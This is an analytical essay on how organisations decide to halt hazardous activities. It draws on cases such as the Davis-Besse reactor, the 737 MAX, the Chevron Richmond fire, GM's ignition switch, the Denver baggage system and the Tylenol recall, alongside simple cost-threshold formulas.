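The owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and the regulator argued about when to shut the reactor down and look for damage. Tubes containing cooling water mixed with boric acid pass through the vessel head, the 80-ton steel lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. Inspecting these tubes thoroughly required a shutdown. In 2001, after another plant found cracks in its tubes, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or justify a delay.

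The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling, and submitted evidence that the reactor could run safely until then. NRC staff initially disagreed. They said in a memo that FirstEnergy had not provided enough information to justify a delay, and that they intended to order the reactor shut down by the end of 2001 (NRC, 2001).

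The order never took effect. The staff and FirstEnergy agreed instead that the reactor would run until 16 February 2002. That date was within two days of the midpoint between the NRC's date and FirstEnergy's, so it looks more like a bargain than a calculation of how long the tubes would stay safe. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says every similar American plant had already found cracks by then.

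During the shutdown, on 7 March, FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid had leaked from the cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised water. The lining was not designed to withstand that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

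The NRC had estimated the risk before it agreed to the delay. GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low and that the NRC had not analysed its uncertainty. Even the low estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted. The NRC also had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so it used guidance written for changes to a plant's licence. It took more than a year to give its reasons for the decision.

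More fundamentally, the NRC had considered only the cracks. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported that the agency said it would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known about the hole. But it could not have found the hole without the inspection it had agreed to postpone. Its inspectors at the plant had seen other clues, including boric acid deposits on the vessel head and in clogged air monitors, but had not recognised how serious these might be. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it rated FirstEnergy a good performer.

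Investigators disagreed with the agency about why it had delayed the shutdown. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002) reported the NRC inspector general's finding that agency officials had "strong justification" for an early shutdown. ENR reported that the inspector general attributed the delay largely to concern about FirstEnergy's finances, a finding the NRC's chairman sharply criticised. The NRC (2003) argued in response that 31 December had never been an inflexible deadline, because owners could always justify a later inspection. This describes the original request fairly but does not explain why the staff changed their minds about FirstEnergy's evidence, and GAO could not determine the reason from the agency's records.

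### The case for partial measures

The National Academies panel wrote in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) that "the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service". Regulators deal with aircraft faults so often that airlines would hardly fly if they grounded a fleet for each one. An instruction to pilots or an extra inspection often removes most of the danger within days.

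How effective a partial measure must be depends on the size of the risk. Let p be the probability of harm without the measure, L the size of the harm, C the cost of stopping and M the cost of the measure. If the measure leaves a fraction r of the risk in place, its expected cost is M + r × p × L. It is cheaper than stopping when

r < (C − M) / (p × L).

The invented firm described earlier would lose $50 million by stopping an activity that could cause $5 billion of harm. If the probability of harm is 4% and a warning to users costs $2 million, the warning is better for society than a stop only if r, the share of the risk that remains, is below 48/200. The warning must therefore remove at least 76% of the risk. At a probability of 12%, it must remove 92%, but a firm that bears only a tenth of the harm would accept a warning that removed 20%.

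Stopping can also cause deaths. If an airline grounds its aircraft, some passengers will drive instead, which is more dangerous per mile than flying. If grounding the MAX for seven months had led people to drive an extra 500 million miles, about five people would have died, at roughly the American rate of one death per 100 million miles. That is as many deaths as the FAA's figures predicted from leaving the aircraft in service. The actual effect might have been much smaller, since airlines could have used older aircraft on many routes. Shutting a reactor raises a similar problem if coal plants replace its electricity, because their smoke damages people's lungs.

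The FAA and Boeing could make a respectable case for their decisions in late 2018. Boeing told FlightGlobal that the FAA's review board had judged the directive and the pilot bulletin sufficient until the new software was ready, and that its own risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's. The cause of the Lion Air crash was also still under investigation. The House Transportation Committee (2019) noted in a hearing paper that the Indonesian authorities' preliminary report contained no analysis and was written before the cockpit voice recorder was recovered.

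The flaw in MCAS was clear, however, even though the accident as a whole was not yet fully understood. The FAA later told Congress that when it issued the directive, it had already decided on a design change as the permanent remedy. It therefore knew that the instruction to pilots was a stopgap, and the question was how well it would work until the repair arrived.

### What makes a partial measure sound

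A partial measure needs a stated effect so that people can later tell whether it worked. "Raise pilots' awareness" is too vague to test. The FAA's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly was precise enough. The formula above can be used to choose such a target. If a warning must remove 76% of the risk to be better than a stop, its sponsors should say in advance that they expect it to remove at least that much.

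Somebody then has to measure whether the warning or training reduced the danger. The number of people who received it is easy to count but doesn't show this. A survey of pilots' knowledge could also have been misleading, because the Ethiopian crew knew which procedure to use and still lost control. A better test would have put ordinary crews in a simulator that reproduced the fault, with all its alarms, and recorded whether they recovered.

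Even a small test could have been informative. If one crew in four responds wrongly, a trial with ten crews has a 94% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.75^10). If only one in 100 does, the chance is about 10%. A failure among the first ten crews would therefore have cast serious doubt on the FAA's assumption. Confirming the assumption would have taken 299 successes in a row, as with the shuttle flights.

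Accidents and near misses also provide a measurement if investigators compare them with what the designers expected. John Cox, an airline safety consultant, told Congress that investigators should make this comparison early in every inquiry and, if a crew or aircraft behaved differently from the assumptions, reassess the risk to the whole fleet without waiting for the final report. He thought the FAA and Boeing should have reviewed their assumptions about pilots after the Lion Air crash.

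The measure also needs a deadline. An optimistic deadline can distort the original decision, because stopping and restarting has fixed costs that are harder to justify for a short wait. An airline that expects a repair in six weeks may reasonably keep flying an aircraft it would have parked had it known the repair would take a year. If the deadline slips, managers should compare all the options again instead of simply extending the measure.

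Finally, managers need to decide what happens if the measure fails or the deadline passes without an answer. The default should be to stop. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue and gives them a reason to finish the test on time.

The two cases meet these criteria to different degrees.

| Criterion | Instructions to 737 MAX pilots | Delay at Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Stated effect | 99 crews in 100 respond correctly within ten seconds | None, since the delay did nothing to reduce the risk |
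| Measurement | The FAA assumed the figure | Only a shutdown could reveal the tubes' condition |
| Deadline | New software expected by July 2019 | 16 February 2002 |
| What followed | Flights continued until evidence linked a second crash to the first | The reactor shut down as agreed |

The Davis-Besse agreement does better on the last two criteria. It led to a stop on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had found new evidence of danger, and the stop exposed a much worse problem than the one under discussion. But the NRC had still accepted several more weeks of a risk that it could not measure. When the missing measurement can only be made during a stop, no one can test whether a partial measure is working in the meantime, so the case for an early, brief shutdown is much stronger.

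A firm can formally satisfy all four criteria and still undermine them, for instance by setting a target so low that any measure would meet it. Engineers facing a hard deadline may also be tempted to release a repair before testing it properly. Both problems are smaller when someone outside the project sets the target and judges the result, and when missing the deadline leads to a pause the firm can tolerate.

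## Who is able to say stop

Somebody has to order a stop, even after a failed test or a missed deadline. In many hazardous industries, anyone working on site has stop-work authority, the formal right to halt a task that seems unsafe. Under the oil company Chevron's policy, the worker stops the job and notifies others, and work resumes once someone has corrected the problem. Refineries and offshore platforms also have emergency shutdown controls, which stop production and put the equipment in a safe state. The company may lose hours or days of output when an operator uses one.

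### Why people hesitate

*Willingness to act* (2016), a briefing from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, quotes workers who called the emergency shutdown control the "P45" button, after the form that British employers give to departing staff. The joke suggests that workers recognised the fear of losing their jobs for pressing it, but the source is "offshore platform banter", so it doesn't show how many of them shared that fear.

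Doubt can hold people back as much as fear. The Energy Institute points out that a cloud above a pump could be steam or smoke, and a puddle could be water or something flammable. People in doubt look to their colleagues, who may be doing the same, or assume that a more senior person knows better. They may also expect an automatic system to catch the problem. Managers can add to the hesitation by officially supporting shutdowns while letting staff see that they would rather avoid them.

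A worker has a stopping threshold too. Let p be the probability of an accident, A the harm that the accident would do to the worker, and B the blame for a needless stop. Stopping is better for the worker when p × A > (1 − p) × B, or

p > B / (A + B).

If an accident would be ten times as bad for the worker as the blame for a needless stop, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A promise not to punish needless stops lowers the blame the worker expects. If the worker only half believes the promise, the threshold falls to about 5%. The promise would have to remove about 90% of the expected blame to bring the threshold down to 1%, which was the threshold for society in the earlier example of the invented firm.

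### The leak at Richmond

Workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had stop-work authority when an operator found a puddle under a pipe 14 feet above the ground at about 3.50 pm on 6 August 2012. The pipe carried oil at nearly 640°F (338°C), about the temperature at which the oil could catch fire in air without a spark. Nobody could isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit. It was leaking about 40 drops a minute, and the first supervisors to arrive thought the leak was serious but not bad enough for a shutdown.

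The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) reports that about 40 people gathered at the leak over the afternoon. Inspectors told them that the pipe was corroding but that its walls should last until 2016, so the group suspected local damage and considered clamping the pipe. To find the hole, they had to remove the insulation. Firefighters pulled at it with a long pole, but gave up when the pipe moved. Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it and began cutting away the metal cover. White vapour came out, but they carried on until the insulation caught fire a few feet from them.

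Hose crews put out the fire and then sprayed off more insulation. By now oil was spurting from the pipe. Managers finally decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours, but the leak suddenly worsened and a cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees. The vapour ignited at 6.33 p.m. All 19 survived, including a firefighter who walked out through the flames, and six employees suffered minor injuries. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the following weeks.

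Several workers had been uneasy, and some had recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally invoked stop-work authority. One told investigators about giving an opinion and then letting the head operator "handle the decisions". Another had suggested stopping to reconsider, but a manager said it was an emergency and the job had to be done immediately. Everybody else seemed to agree, and the worker did not want to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

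Having 40 people present did not help. People at the scene of a leak do not decide independently. Each can take the others' silence as a sign that the situation is under control, so 40 people may provide little more protection than one. If they had decided independently, each with only a 10% chance of ordering a stop, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 98.5% (1 − 0.9^40).

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Richmond's workers had successfully used their authority to stop work in simpler cases, such as when a colleague skipped a procedural step or wore the wrong protective equipment. Stopping work over a process leak is harder because the danger is uncertain and the worker must overrule a group that includes managers. The Board also found that workers had faced the same difficulty before a fatal fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in 1999. By the time someone has to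 object, contractors are already on site and the pressure to finish is at its highest.

Chevron had some warning of the problem. In a 2008 survey, 95% of its operators and mechanics at Richmond wanted people to stop any unsafe activity they saw, but only 68% said they did so themselves. By 2010, the share who thought that stopping work could get someone into trouble had risen from 7% to 12%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also reported a significant fall, from 77% to 64%, in the share of managers and engineers who would stop any unsafe activity. However, only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008, and a standard comparison of the two samples would show a difference this large by chance about one time in nine.

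Braver workers might still have lost the argument, because the inspectors' reassurance was wrong. The inspectors had measured the pipe mostly at fittings whose steel contained plenty of silicon, which slows this kind of corrosion. The section that burst contained very little silicon, and low-silicon steel can corrode up to 16 times faster. In 2009, Chevron's own metallurgists had recommended that refineries inspect every section of pipes like this one. But the group planning Richmond's maintenance rejected proposals to inspect or replace the section that later failed, partly because the existing measurements looked good. Staff could have appealed to the unit's manager but never did.

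### Waiting for permission at Piper Alpha

Managers with the power to stop an operation may still think they need approval from above. On 6 July 1988 an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil ashore through pipelines connected to Piper Alpha's, and both kept pumping after the explosion. Claymore's manager continued production for about an hour while he sought approval to stop from the company on shore. Pressure in the shared line helped to push oil back to the burning platform. The disaster killed 167 men. Nobody can know how many would have lived if the other platforms had stopped at once, because gas pipelines also burst and fed the fire.

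A company can avoid delays in stopping production by requiring managers to get permission to continue instead of permission to stop. If a neighbouring platform is on fire and no one onshore answers, production stops by default. The rule will cause some needless shutdowns when a radio fails or a report is exaggerated, but it still works if the emergency cuts off communications.

### Abandoned landings

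Pilots can make a stop decision that costs much less than shutting down a refinery. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing when it descends past a certain height, often 1,000 feet, most airlines' rules require the crew to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews abandon only about 3% of these unstable approaches. About 4% of all approaches are unstable, so in a million approaches, crews would continue about 38,800 of the 40,000 they should abandon.

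To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about unstable approaches they had flown. If a pilot had recently gone around on one approach and continued to land on another, the researchers randomly chose which one the pilot should describe. The pilots answered on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Statement | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
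| The company would support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Passengers created pressure to land | 3.61 | 3.80 |
| We should not have made the decision we did | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Fear of being punished for going around does little to explain why pilots land from unstable approaches. Only 4% of the pilots describing an unstable landing said that their company reprimanded crews for going around, while 45% said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. The pilots rated their own experience as the strongest influence on their decision, followed by the competence of the crew. Company pressure to land came near the bottom. Pressure from colleagues mattered somewhat more, and many pilots considered the official criteria unrealistic. They continued mainly because they thought they could land safely, and they were nearly always right.

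The survey relies on memory, and pilots who regret a decision may describe it differently from how it seemed at the time. Pilots who went around were also more likely to report wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway, so part of the difference in perceived risk probably reflected a real difference in risk. Colleagues may also have influenced the decision. Blajev and Curtis report that 56% of the pilots describing a go-around recalled somebody prompting the crew to abandon the landing, compared with 13% of those who continued. But a colleague is more likely to speak up when an approach is obviously bad.

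Going around every time the current rules require it might not be the safest policy. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent about half of all aviation accidents, but their estimate does not subtract the accidents that thousands of extra go-arounds would cause. They accept that the criteria may require go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low, and propose revising the criteria. A rule that pilots break 97% of the time also does little to help them recognise the few approaches that are truly dangerous.

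### GM's ignition switch

In a large company, the people with the authority to stop an activity may never see the danger. For 11 years General Motors (GM) failed to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars whose ignition switches turned too easily. A key could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags. By June 2014 GM had recalled about 2.6 million cars, and 13 deaths had been linked to the fault.

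GM hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why it had taken so long to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. His team interviewed more than 230 people. *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas's 2014 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes a series of groups that each lacked an important fact. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes his finding about the last group.

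| Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and committees, 2004–2005 | The key could slip and stall the car | The airbags would then fail |
| Investigators, 2007–2013 | Airbags were failing in crashes | An engineer had changed the switch in 2006 |
| Executives deciding on a recall, December 2013 | Staff had proposed a recall | People had died |

One engineer could have told investigators part of what they were missing. He had approved the original switch although it fell far below GM's specification, and in 2006 he authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, so investigators could not understand why later cars had so much less trouble. He told them he had never changed the switch. An expert working for a crash victim's lawyer finally took old and new switches apart and compared them.

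The early committees had not treated the stalling as a safety defect. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, wrote in Time that GM had classified it as a "customer convenience issue". This label allowed the committees to ask whether a repair was worth the money, which is a reasonable question about an inconvenience but not about a dangerous fault. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM rejected the possible repairs as too costly and sent dealers a bulletin advising customers not to hang too much from their key rings. The bulletin left out the word "stall" because it might suggest a more serious safety problem.

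According to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost. That can be true even though committees turned down repairs because of their price. Once they had classified the fault as an inconvenience, they no longer weighed safety against price. However, the choice of "stall" as a word to avoid suggests that somebody saw how the "inconvenience" label might be challenged.

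Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, names two of the committees that GM had created to consider changes to cars in production. One included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that they could spot effects on other systems, yet the company missed the link to the airbags for years. Employees had names for what happened in such meetings. Fortune (2014) reported a congresswoman's description of the "GM nod", in which everybody agreed with a proposal and then did nothing. In the "GM salute", which GM Authority (2014) quotes from the report, people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible.

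A committee can approve a repair without making anyone responsible for carrying it out. To prevent this, it could name one person to complete the repair by a certain date, and give that person the authority to halt sales if it isn't done by then. GM's engineers would still have needed to know how the switch affected the airbags, but someone responsible for fixing the switch would have had a stronger reason to find out.

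### The Terra Nova start-up

Successful stops are harder to study because they usually leave no accident to investigate. *Prevent Disastrous Decisions* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2020) describes one at Terra Nova, an oil field about 350 kilometres off Newfoundland. A floating production vessel there was about to begin work when a safety joint failed on one of its flow lines. The senior vice-president of operations delayed the start-up, which cost the company a significant tax credit. Starting on time could have caused a disastrous oil spill.

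The executive knew about the failed joint and had the power to act on it, so no junior worker had to persuade a reluctant superior. The same was true at the Dolphin gas project in Qatar, where a vice-president stopped production because a small leak threatened to expose workers to poisonous hydrogen sulphide. He restarted production at lower pressure after a risk assessment. AIChE acknowledges that many such stories are anecdotal. Nobody knows whether the failed joint or the leak would have led to a disaster, and companies have little reason to publicise shutdowns that proved unnecessary.

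Senior managers can also make it easier for others to stop. In a case from the Energy Institute, two operators on an offshore facility found a leak and delayed starting a compressor for 12 hours while the leak was repaired. The vice-president in charge publicly praised them. Their colleagues then had a recent example of people being praised for delaying production, which is probably more convincing than a written promise.

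### Which arrangements work

Most of the evidence for the usual remedies comes from surveys and accident investigations. These can show why people failed to stop, but they rarely compare similar workplaces with and without a remedy.

No-blame guarantees address a real fear, like that of the Richmond worker who did not want to "take any flack". But the pilots' answers suggest that a guarantee is not enough by itself. Most expected their companies to support a go-around, yet crews abandoned only 3% of unstable approaches. Blame matters less when people do not believe they are in danger. Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers also follow up every unstable landing, without punishing the crew, and set targets for compliance. A couple of airlines told them privately that their crews went around nearly every time, so much higher rates seem possible. Without published data, it is hard to tell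 what those airlines did differently.

The case for automatic trips is stronger. A trip shuts equipment down when an instrument reading crosses a set limit, so nobody has to overcome fear or contradict a manager. Engineers can also test it before an emergency. But trips work only for dangers that an instrument can measure, and the first sign of trouble at Richmond was a puddle. A faulty sensor can also make an automatic system dangerous, as it did with MCAS on the 737 MAX, and staff can switch a trip off. OpenAI requires teams to pause after a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule has a similar advantage to a trip, but it still relies on people to carry out the pause.

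Automatic alerts leave the decision to a person but make the danger harder to overlook. Blajev and Curtis think alerts for unstable approaches could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions, partly because pilots respond quickly and predictably to automatic terrain warnings. This expectation is reasonable, but it isn't based on measurements of the alerts' effect.

The case for independent reporting lines rests mainly on examples of failure. If a warning has to pass through five levels of management, and each passes it on intact 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 33% of the time. Adding a separate route that works half the time would raise this to 66%, provided the two routes fail independently. At GM, executives might have learned of the deaths through such a route before they considered the recall. But the Challenger engineers spoke directly to NASA and still could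 not prevent the launch. Chevron's metallurgists worked in a separate corporate unit, outside the refinery's management, but could only recommend an inspection, not order one.

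## What finally brings a stop

Organisations eventually stop many activities that they have defended for years. Management scholars call it de-escalation when an organisation reduces or ends its commitment to a failing course of action. They have studied it much less than escalation, and most of the detailed cases concern computer projects that ran late. These cases show more about how organisations give up expensive commitments than about how they respond to danger.

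### Denver's baggage system

In *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects*, Montealegre and Keil (2000) studied the automated baggage system at Denver International Airport and divided de-escalation into four phases. The managers recognised the problem, re-examined the course they had chosen, looked for alternatives and carried out an exit. Montealegre and Keil retold the case for managers in *Cutting Your Losses*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review.

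In April 1992 the city of Denver signed a $175.6 million contract with BAE Automated Systems for 3,100 computer-controlled carts that would carry bags along tracks throughout its new airport. The airport was due to open in October 1993, but construction problems and then the baggage system delayed it. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch the first test, with 7,000 bags. So much went wrong that staff halted the test, and the reporters saw clothes lying in piles under the tracks. Wellington Webb, the mayor, postponed the opening indefinitely but still insisted that the airport would not open until he had seen the system work.

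The delay was costing about $1 million a day, and the city had bonds to repay. Webb shifted his focus from finishing the baggage system to opening the airport. By early August he had ordered an old-fashioned alternative, in which staff would move the bags with propane-powered tugs and carts. At that rate, the months since the test had cost about $100 million, more than half the price of the original contract.

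| Phase | What happened at Denver | What moved the project on |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | Webb postponed the opening | The test failed in front of reporters |
| Re-examining the course | Opening the airport became the goal | Each day of delay cost $1 million |
| Seeking alternatives | The city considered tugs and carts | A consultant's report made them respectable |
| Carrying out an exit | The city built the manual system | Talks with United Airlines and BAE settled their objections |

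United had ordered its own automated system from BAE before the city adopted the idea, and tried to block the change. Webb had assumed he could set the terms of the exit, but he had to negotiate. United kept a smaller, semi-automated system for its own concourse, and the other two concourses used carts. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and nearly $2 billion over budget.

City officials called the carts a temporary fix and a "future backup system", and blamed BAE for the failure. This spared them from admitting that the original decision was a mistake. If people escalate partly to justify themselves, such explanations make stopping easier. They also make it harder for the next manager to learn from the mistake.

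### The cancellation of Taurus

Keil and Montealegre found the same phases in Taurus, a London Stock Exchange project to replace paper share certificates with electronic records. Peter Rawlins became the exchange's chief executive in November 1989. He later said he had doubted the project from the day he arrived but that colleagues kept telling him to leave it alone, which he did for three years.

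By mid-1992, the exchange had spent £14 million modifying a software package, a job it had expected to cost £1 million, and only half the work was complete. The brokers and banks that were supposed to use Taurus had begun to doubt it openly, as had the press. That autumn Rawlins refused to pay for 18 more consultants and hired Andersen Consulting to review the project. Andersen estimated that Taurus needed three more years, and Rawlins decided to stop it.

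Rawlins then looked for an alternative, mainly to persuade his board. The exchange's existing system could cope for the time being, and a simpler replacement could follow. He also hired a senior partner of Coopers & Lybrand, which had been overseeing Taurus, because he expected the board to dismiss Andersen's findings unless Coopers agreed, which it broadly did. Rawlins offered to take the blame, and he resigned when the exchange announced the cancellation in March 1993. The exchange had spent more than £80 million, and firms in the City of London had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for the system.

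Most of this account comes from Rawlins, and it flatters him by making him the only early sceptic. MIT Sloan Management Review presents the match between Taurus and Denver as evidence that the four phases apply to a range of projects. Two cases are weak support for that, especially since almost any considered decision to abandon a project would include something like these phases. The phases were also out of order at Taurus, because Rawlins made up his mind before he looked for alternatives.

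Cases where a similar event failed to bring a stop are more informative. In August 1991 the exchange asked Coopers to review Taurus. Coopers judged the project still feasible, and the board funded it until March 1993. A Coopers partner was already supervising the work, so the firm was partly judging its own performance. In California, an independent firm concluded in January 1997 that the state would probably never fix its new child-support computer system, and the state cancelled it ten months later. An outside review seems to help most when the reviewer has no stake in the project and an executive already wants to act on the findings.

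### New leaders

Two cases cannot settle whether replacing the person in charge helps. Rawlins, a newcomer, let a failing project run for three years, while Webb reversed course even though he had been mayor when Denver signed its contract. Banks offer much larger samples. A bank admits that a loan was a mistake when it expects the borrower to default and sets money aside for the loss (a provision), or when it later writes the loan off.

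*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among a bank's senior managers predicted larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs, but neither of these predicted turnover. This counts against the idea that banks were dismissing managers whose loans had already gone bad. A hidden cause, such as an owner's decision to clean up the bank, could still have led to both the new managers and the write-offs.

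In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar studied Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, whatever the bank's performance. The incoming chief executives increased provisions and reduced lending. This is stronger evidence that new leaders themselves make a difference than changes that follow departures poor performance may have caused.

Early losses reported by new leaders do not prove that their predecessors were biased, because a new chief executive can blame those losses on the last one, and starting from a low point makes later profits look better. The share prices of the Indian banks fell after the changes. Investors may have learned that the loans were worse than they had thought, or they may have considered the new leaders too cautious.

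Replacing people can also cause harm. Drexler and Schoar, in *Do Relationships Matter*, found that borrowers whose loan officers were on leave were less likely to receive new loans from the bank and more likely to miss payments or default. These effects were smaller when the bank had expected the absence. In a hazardous plant, an experienced manager may know things about the equipment that nobody has written down, so replacing that manager suddenly could make the plant more dangerous for a time.

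### Blame and reassurance

Staw and Ross advised firms in 1987 to replace managers partway through a project and to make failure less threatening for those who stayed. A firm could tell a manager that the original decision was sensible even though it turned out badly. The manager would then have less to fear from admitting failure, which should make stopping easier.

*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation of Commitment* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested both ideas on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering company. Each read that the company had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had authorised to win a $1 million sale, and that a competitor now seemed likely to win it. Half read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the others that a predecessor had. Within each group, half read that the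 decision had shown good judgement and half that it had shown poor judgement.

Participants could stop and lose $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Continuing was the worse bet, with an expected loss of $80,000.

| Who authorised the spending | Verdict on the decision | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) |
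| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Reassurance made people who felt responsible more willing to continue, apparently because they thought the next $40,000 was less risky. Staw and Ross had expected the opposite. Changing the decision-maker made little difference on average, as 50% of those responsible continued, compared with 45% of those who were not. Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm may do better to keep the original managers and present bad results to them bluntly.

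The experiment cannot show that blame made people stop, because the wording of the choice changed along with the feedback. Participants who received reassurance could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while those who received criticism had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. The sale was also hypothetical, so the participants' careers were not at risk.

Barton and colleagues gave every participant an accurate account of the project's position, which real managers often lack. A manager who expects blame for bad results has a reason to conceal them. *De-Escalating IT Projects* recommends rewarding people who report bad news, and mentions organisations that remind staff to bring only bad news to project reviews. A firm can do both if it criticises the project harshly but treats the person who reported the trouble well. Many managers will find this difficult, particularly when that person also caused the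 trouble.

### Monitoring and its side effects

Closer supervision has a similar problem. In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that both extra monitoring and a change of decision-maker reduced escalation in a bank's commercial lending. However, some lenders resisted downgrading risky borrowers, apparently to avoid the intervention, and increased their commitment to those borrowers instead.

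When a serious rating triggers an independent review, some safety managers will rate serious problems, such as major leaks, as minor, and the reviewers will never see them. General Motors' classification of its stalling cars as an inconvenience had much the same effect, whatever the motive. A firm can reduce the problem by having someone else assign the rating or by reviewing a random sample of the minor cases. If the reviewers check one minor case in ten, a manager who hides five serious leaks has about a 41% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9⁵).

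Requiring people to actively choose to continue may also help. In a 2015 lecture, Helga Drummond, a management scholar who studied Taurus, described an experiment by Jeffrey Rubin and Joel Brockner. Participants tried to solve a crossword for a cash prize that shrank over time, while they queued for a dictionary that did not exist. They could leave early with a smaller sum, but 87% stayed past the point where waiting was worthwhile. In a later experiment, people who had to decide repeatedly to stay in a game became less trapped than people who stayed by default. A firm could copy this by letting approval for a hazardous activity lapse every month unless a named manager renews it. But renewal may become a formality, as the repeated waivers did before the Challenger disaster.

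### How long medicines stay on sale

Medicines provide some of the best evidence on the timing of real safety decisions. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median gap between the first report of an adverse reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. For a quarter of the medicines it was a year or less, and for another quarter it was 15 years or more. The gap did not consistently shorten over time.

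Anecdotal reports were the evidence for 72% of the withdrawals, so regulators and companies often acted without the kind of trial that settled the Vioxx dispute. They also reached different conclusions about the same drugs, withdrawing only 43 of the 462 medicines worldwide and 179 in just one country.

The six-year figure does not measure unjustified delay, because the review counts from a report whose importance became clear later. Doctors report many suspected reactions that turn out to have nothing to do with the medicine, and the first report of a real one may look no different from the rest. A fair test would count from the point when a reasonable observer, with the information then available, would have put the risk above the stopping threshold, but that point is much harder to date.

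### Five triggers

A firm acting in its own interest stops when the probability of harm, p, exceeds C/(s × L), where C is the firm's cost of stopping, L is the total harm and s is the share of that harm the firm bears. The events that commonly bring a stop affect different terms in this comparison or take the decision away from the firm.

| Trigger | How it works | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
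| A harm nobody can dispute | It raises the estimate of p | Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial against a placebo |
| A regulator | It removes the firm's choice | The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019 |
| Customers or insurers | Lost customers lower C, and lost insurance raises s | Brokers and banks lost confidence in Taurus in 1992 |
| A new leader | The leader has no need to defend the first decision | New heads of Indian banks increased provisions |
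| A cheap exit | It lowers C | The owner of Shoreham gave up the plant under an agreement with the state |

Several of these triggers can stop an activity without changing anybody's mind about the danger. The invented firm in the earlier examples would lose $50 million by stopping and would bear $500 million of the harm, so its threshold for stopping is a 10% probability of harm. It estimates the probability at 6% and continues. If frightened customers were leaving anyway, and stopping would cost the firm only $20 million more, the threshold would fall to 4% and the firm would stop, with its estimate still at 6%.

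The triggers also tend to arrive together. Over four months at Denver, the failed test, the daily cost and the availability of ordinary carts all favoured a stop. A single case rarely shows which trigger was necessary, but the classification can suggest where an outsider might apply pressure. For example, a regulator that wants an early stop could offer a firm help with the cost of closing instead of waiting for proof that would convince the firm.

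### Tylenol

Johnson & Johnson's recall of the painkiller Tylenol is a standard example of a fast stop. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. The company first recalled particular batches. About a week after the deaths began, it recalled the capsules throughout the United States, some 31 million bottles worth more than $100 million at retail.

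The company's decision was unusually easy. Cyanide kills within minutes or hours and laboratories can identify it, so nobody could argue that the victims might have died anyway. The poisoned bottles came from more than one factory, yet the deaths were all around Chicago. Investigators therefore concluded that someone had tampered with the bottles after they left the factories, so no executive had to admit to approving a dangerous product. Admirers often credit the decision to the company's written credo, which puts the people who use its products first, and the credo may also have helped.

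The company also had a clear remedy. It put the capsules back on sale within months in tamper-evident packages, and it could keep selling Tylenol tablets in the meantime. Many customers would have avoided the capsules after the news from Chicago, so leaving them on the shelves would have earned little.

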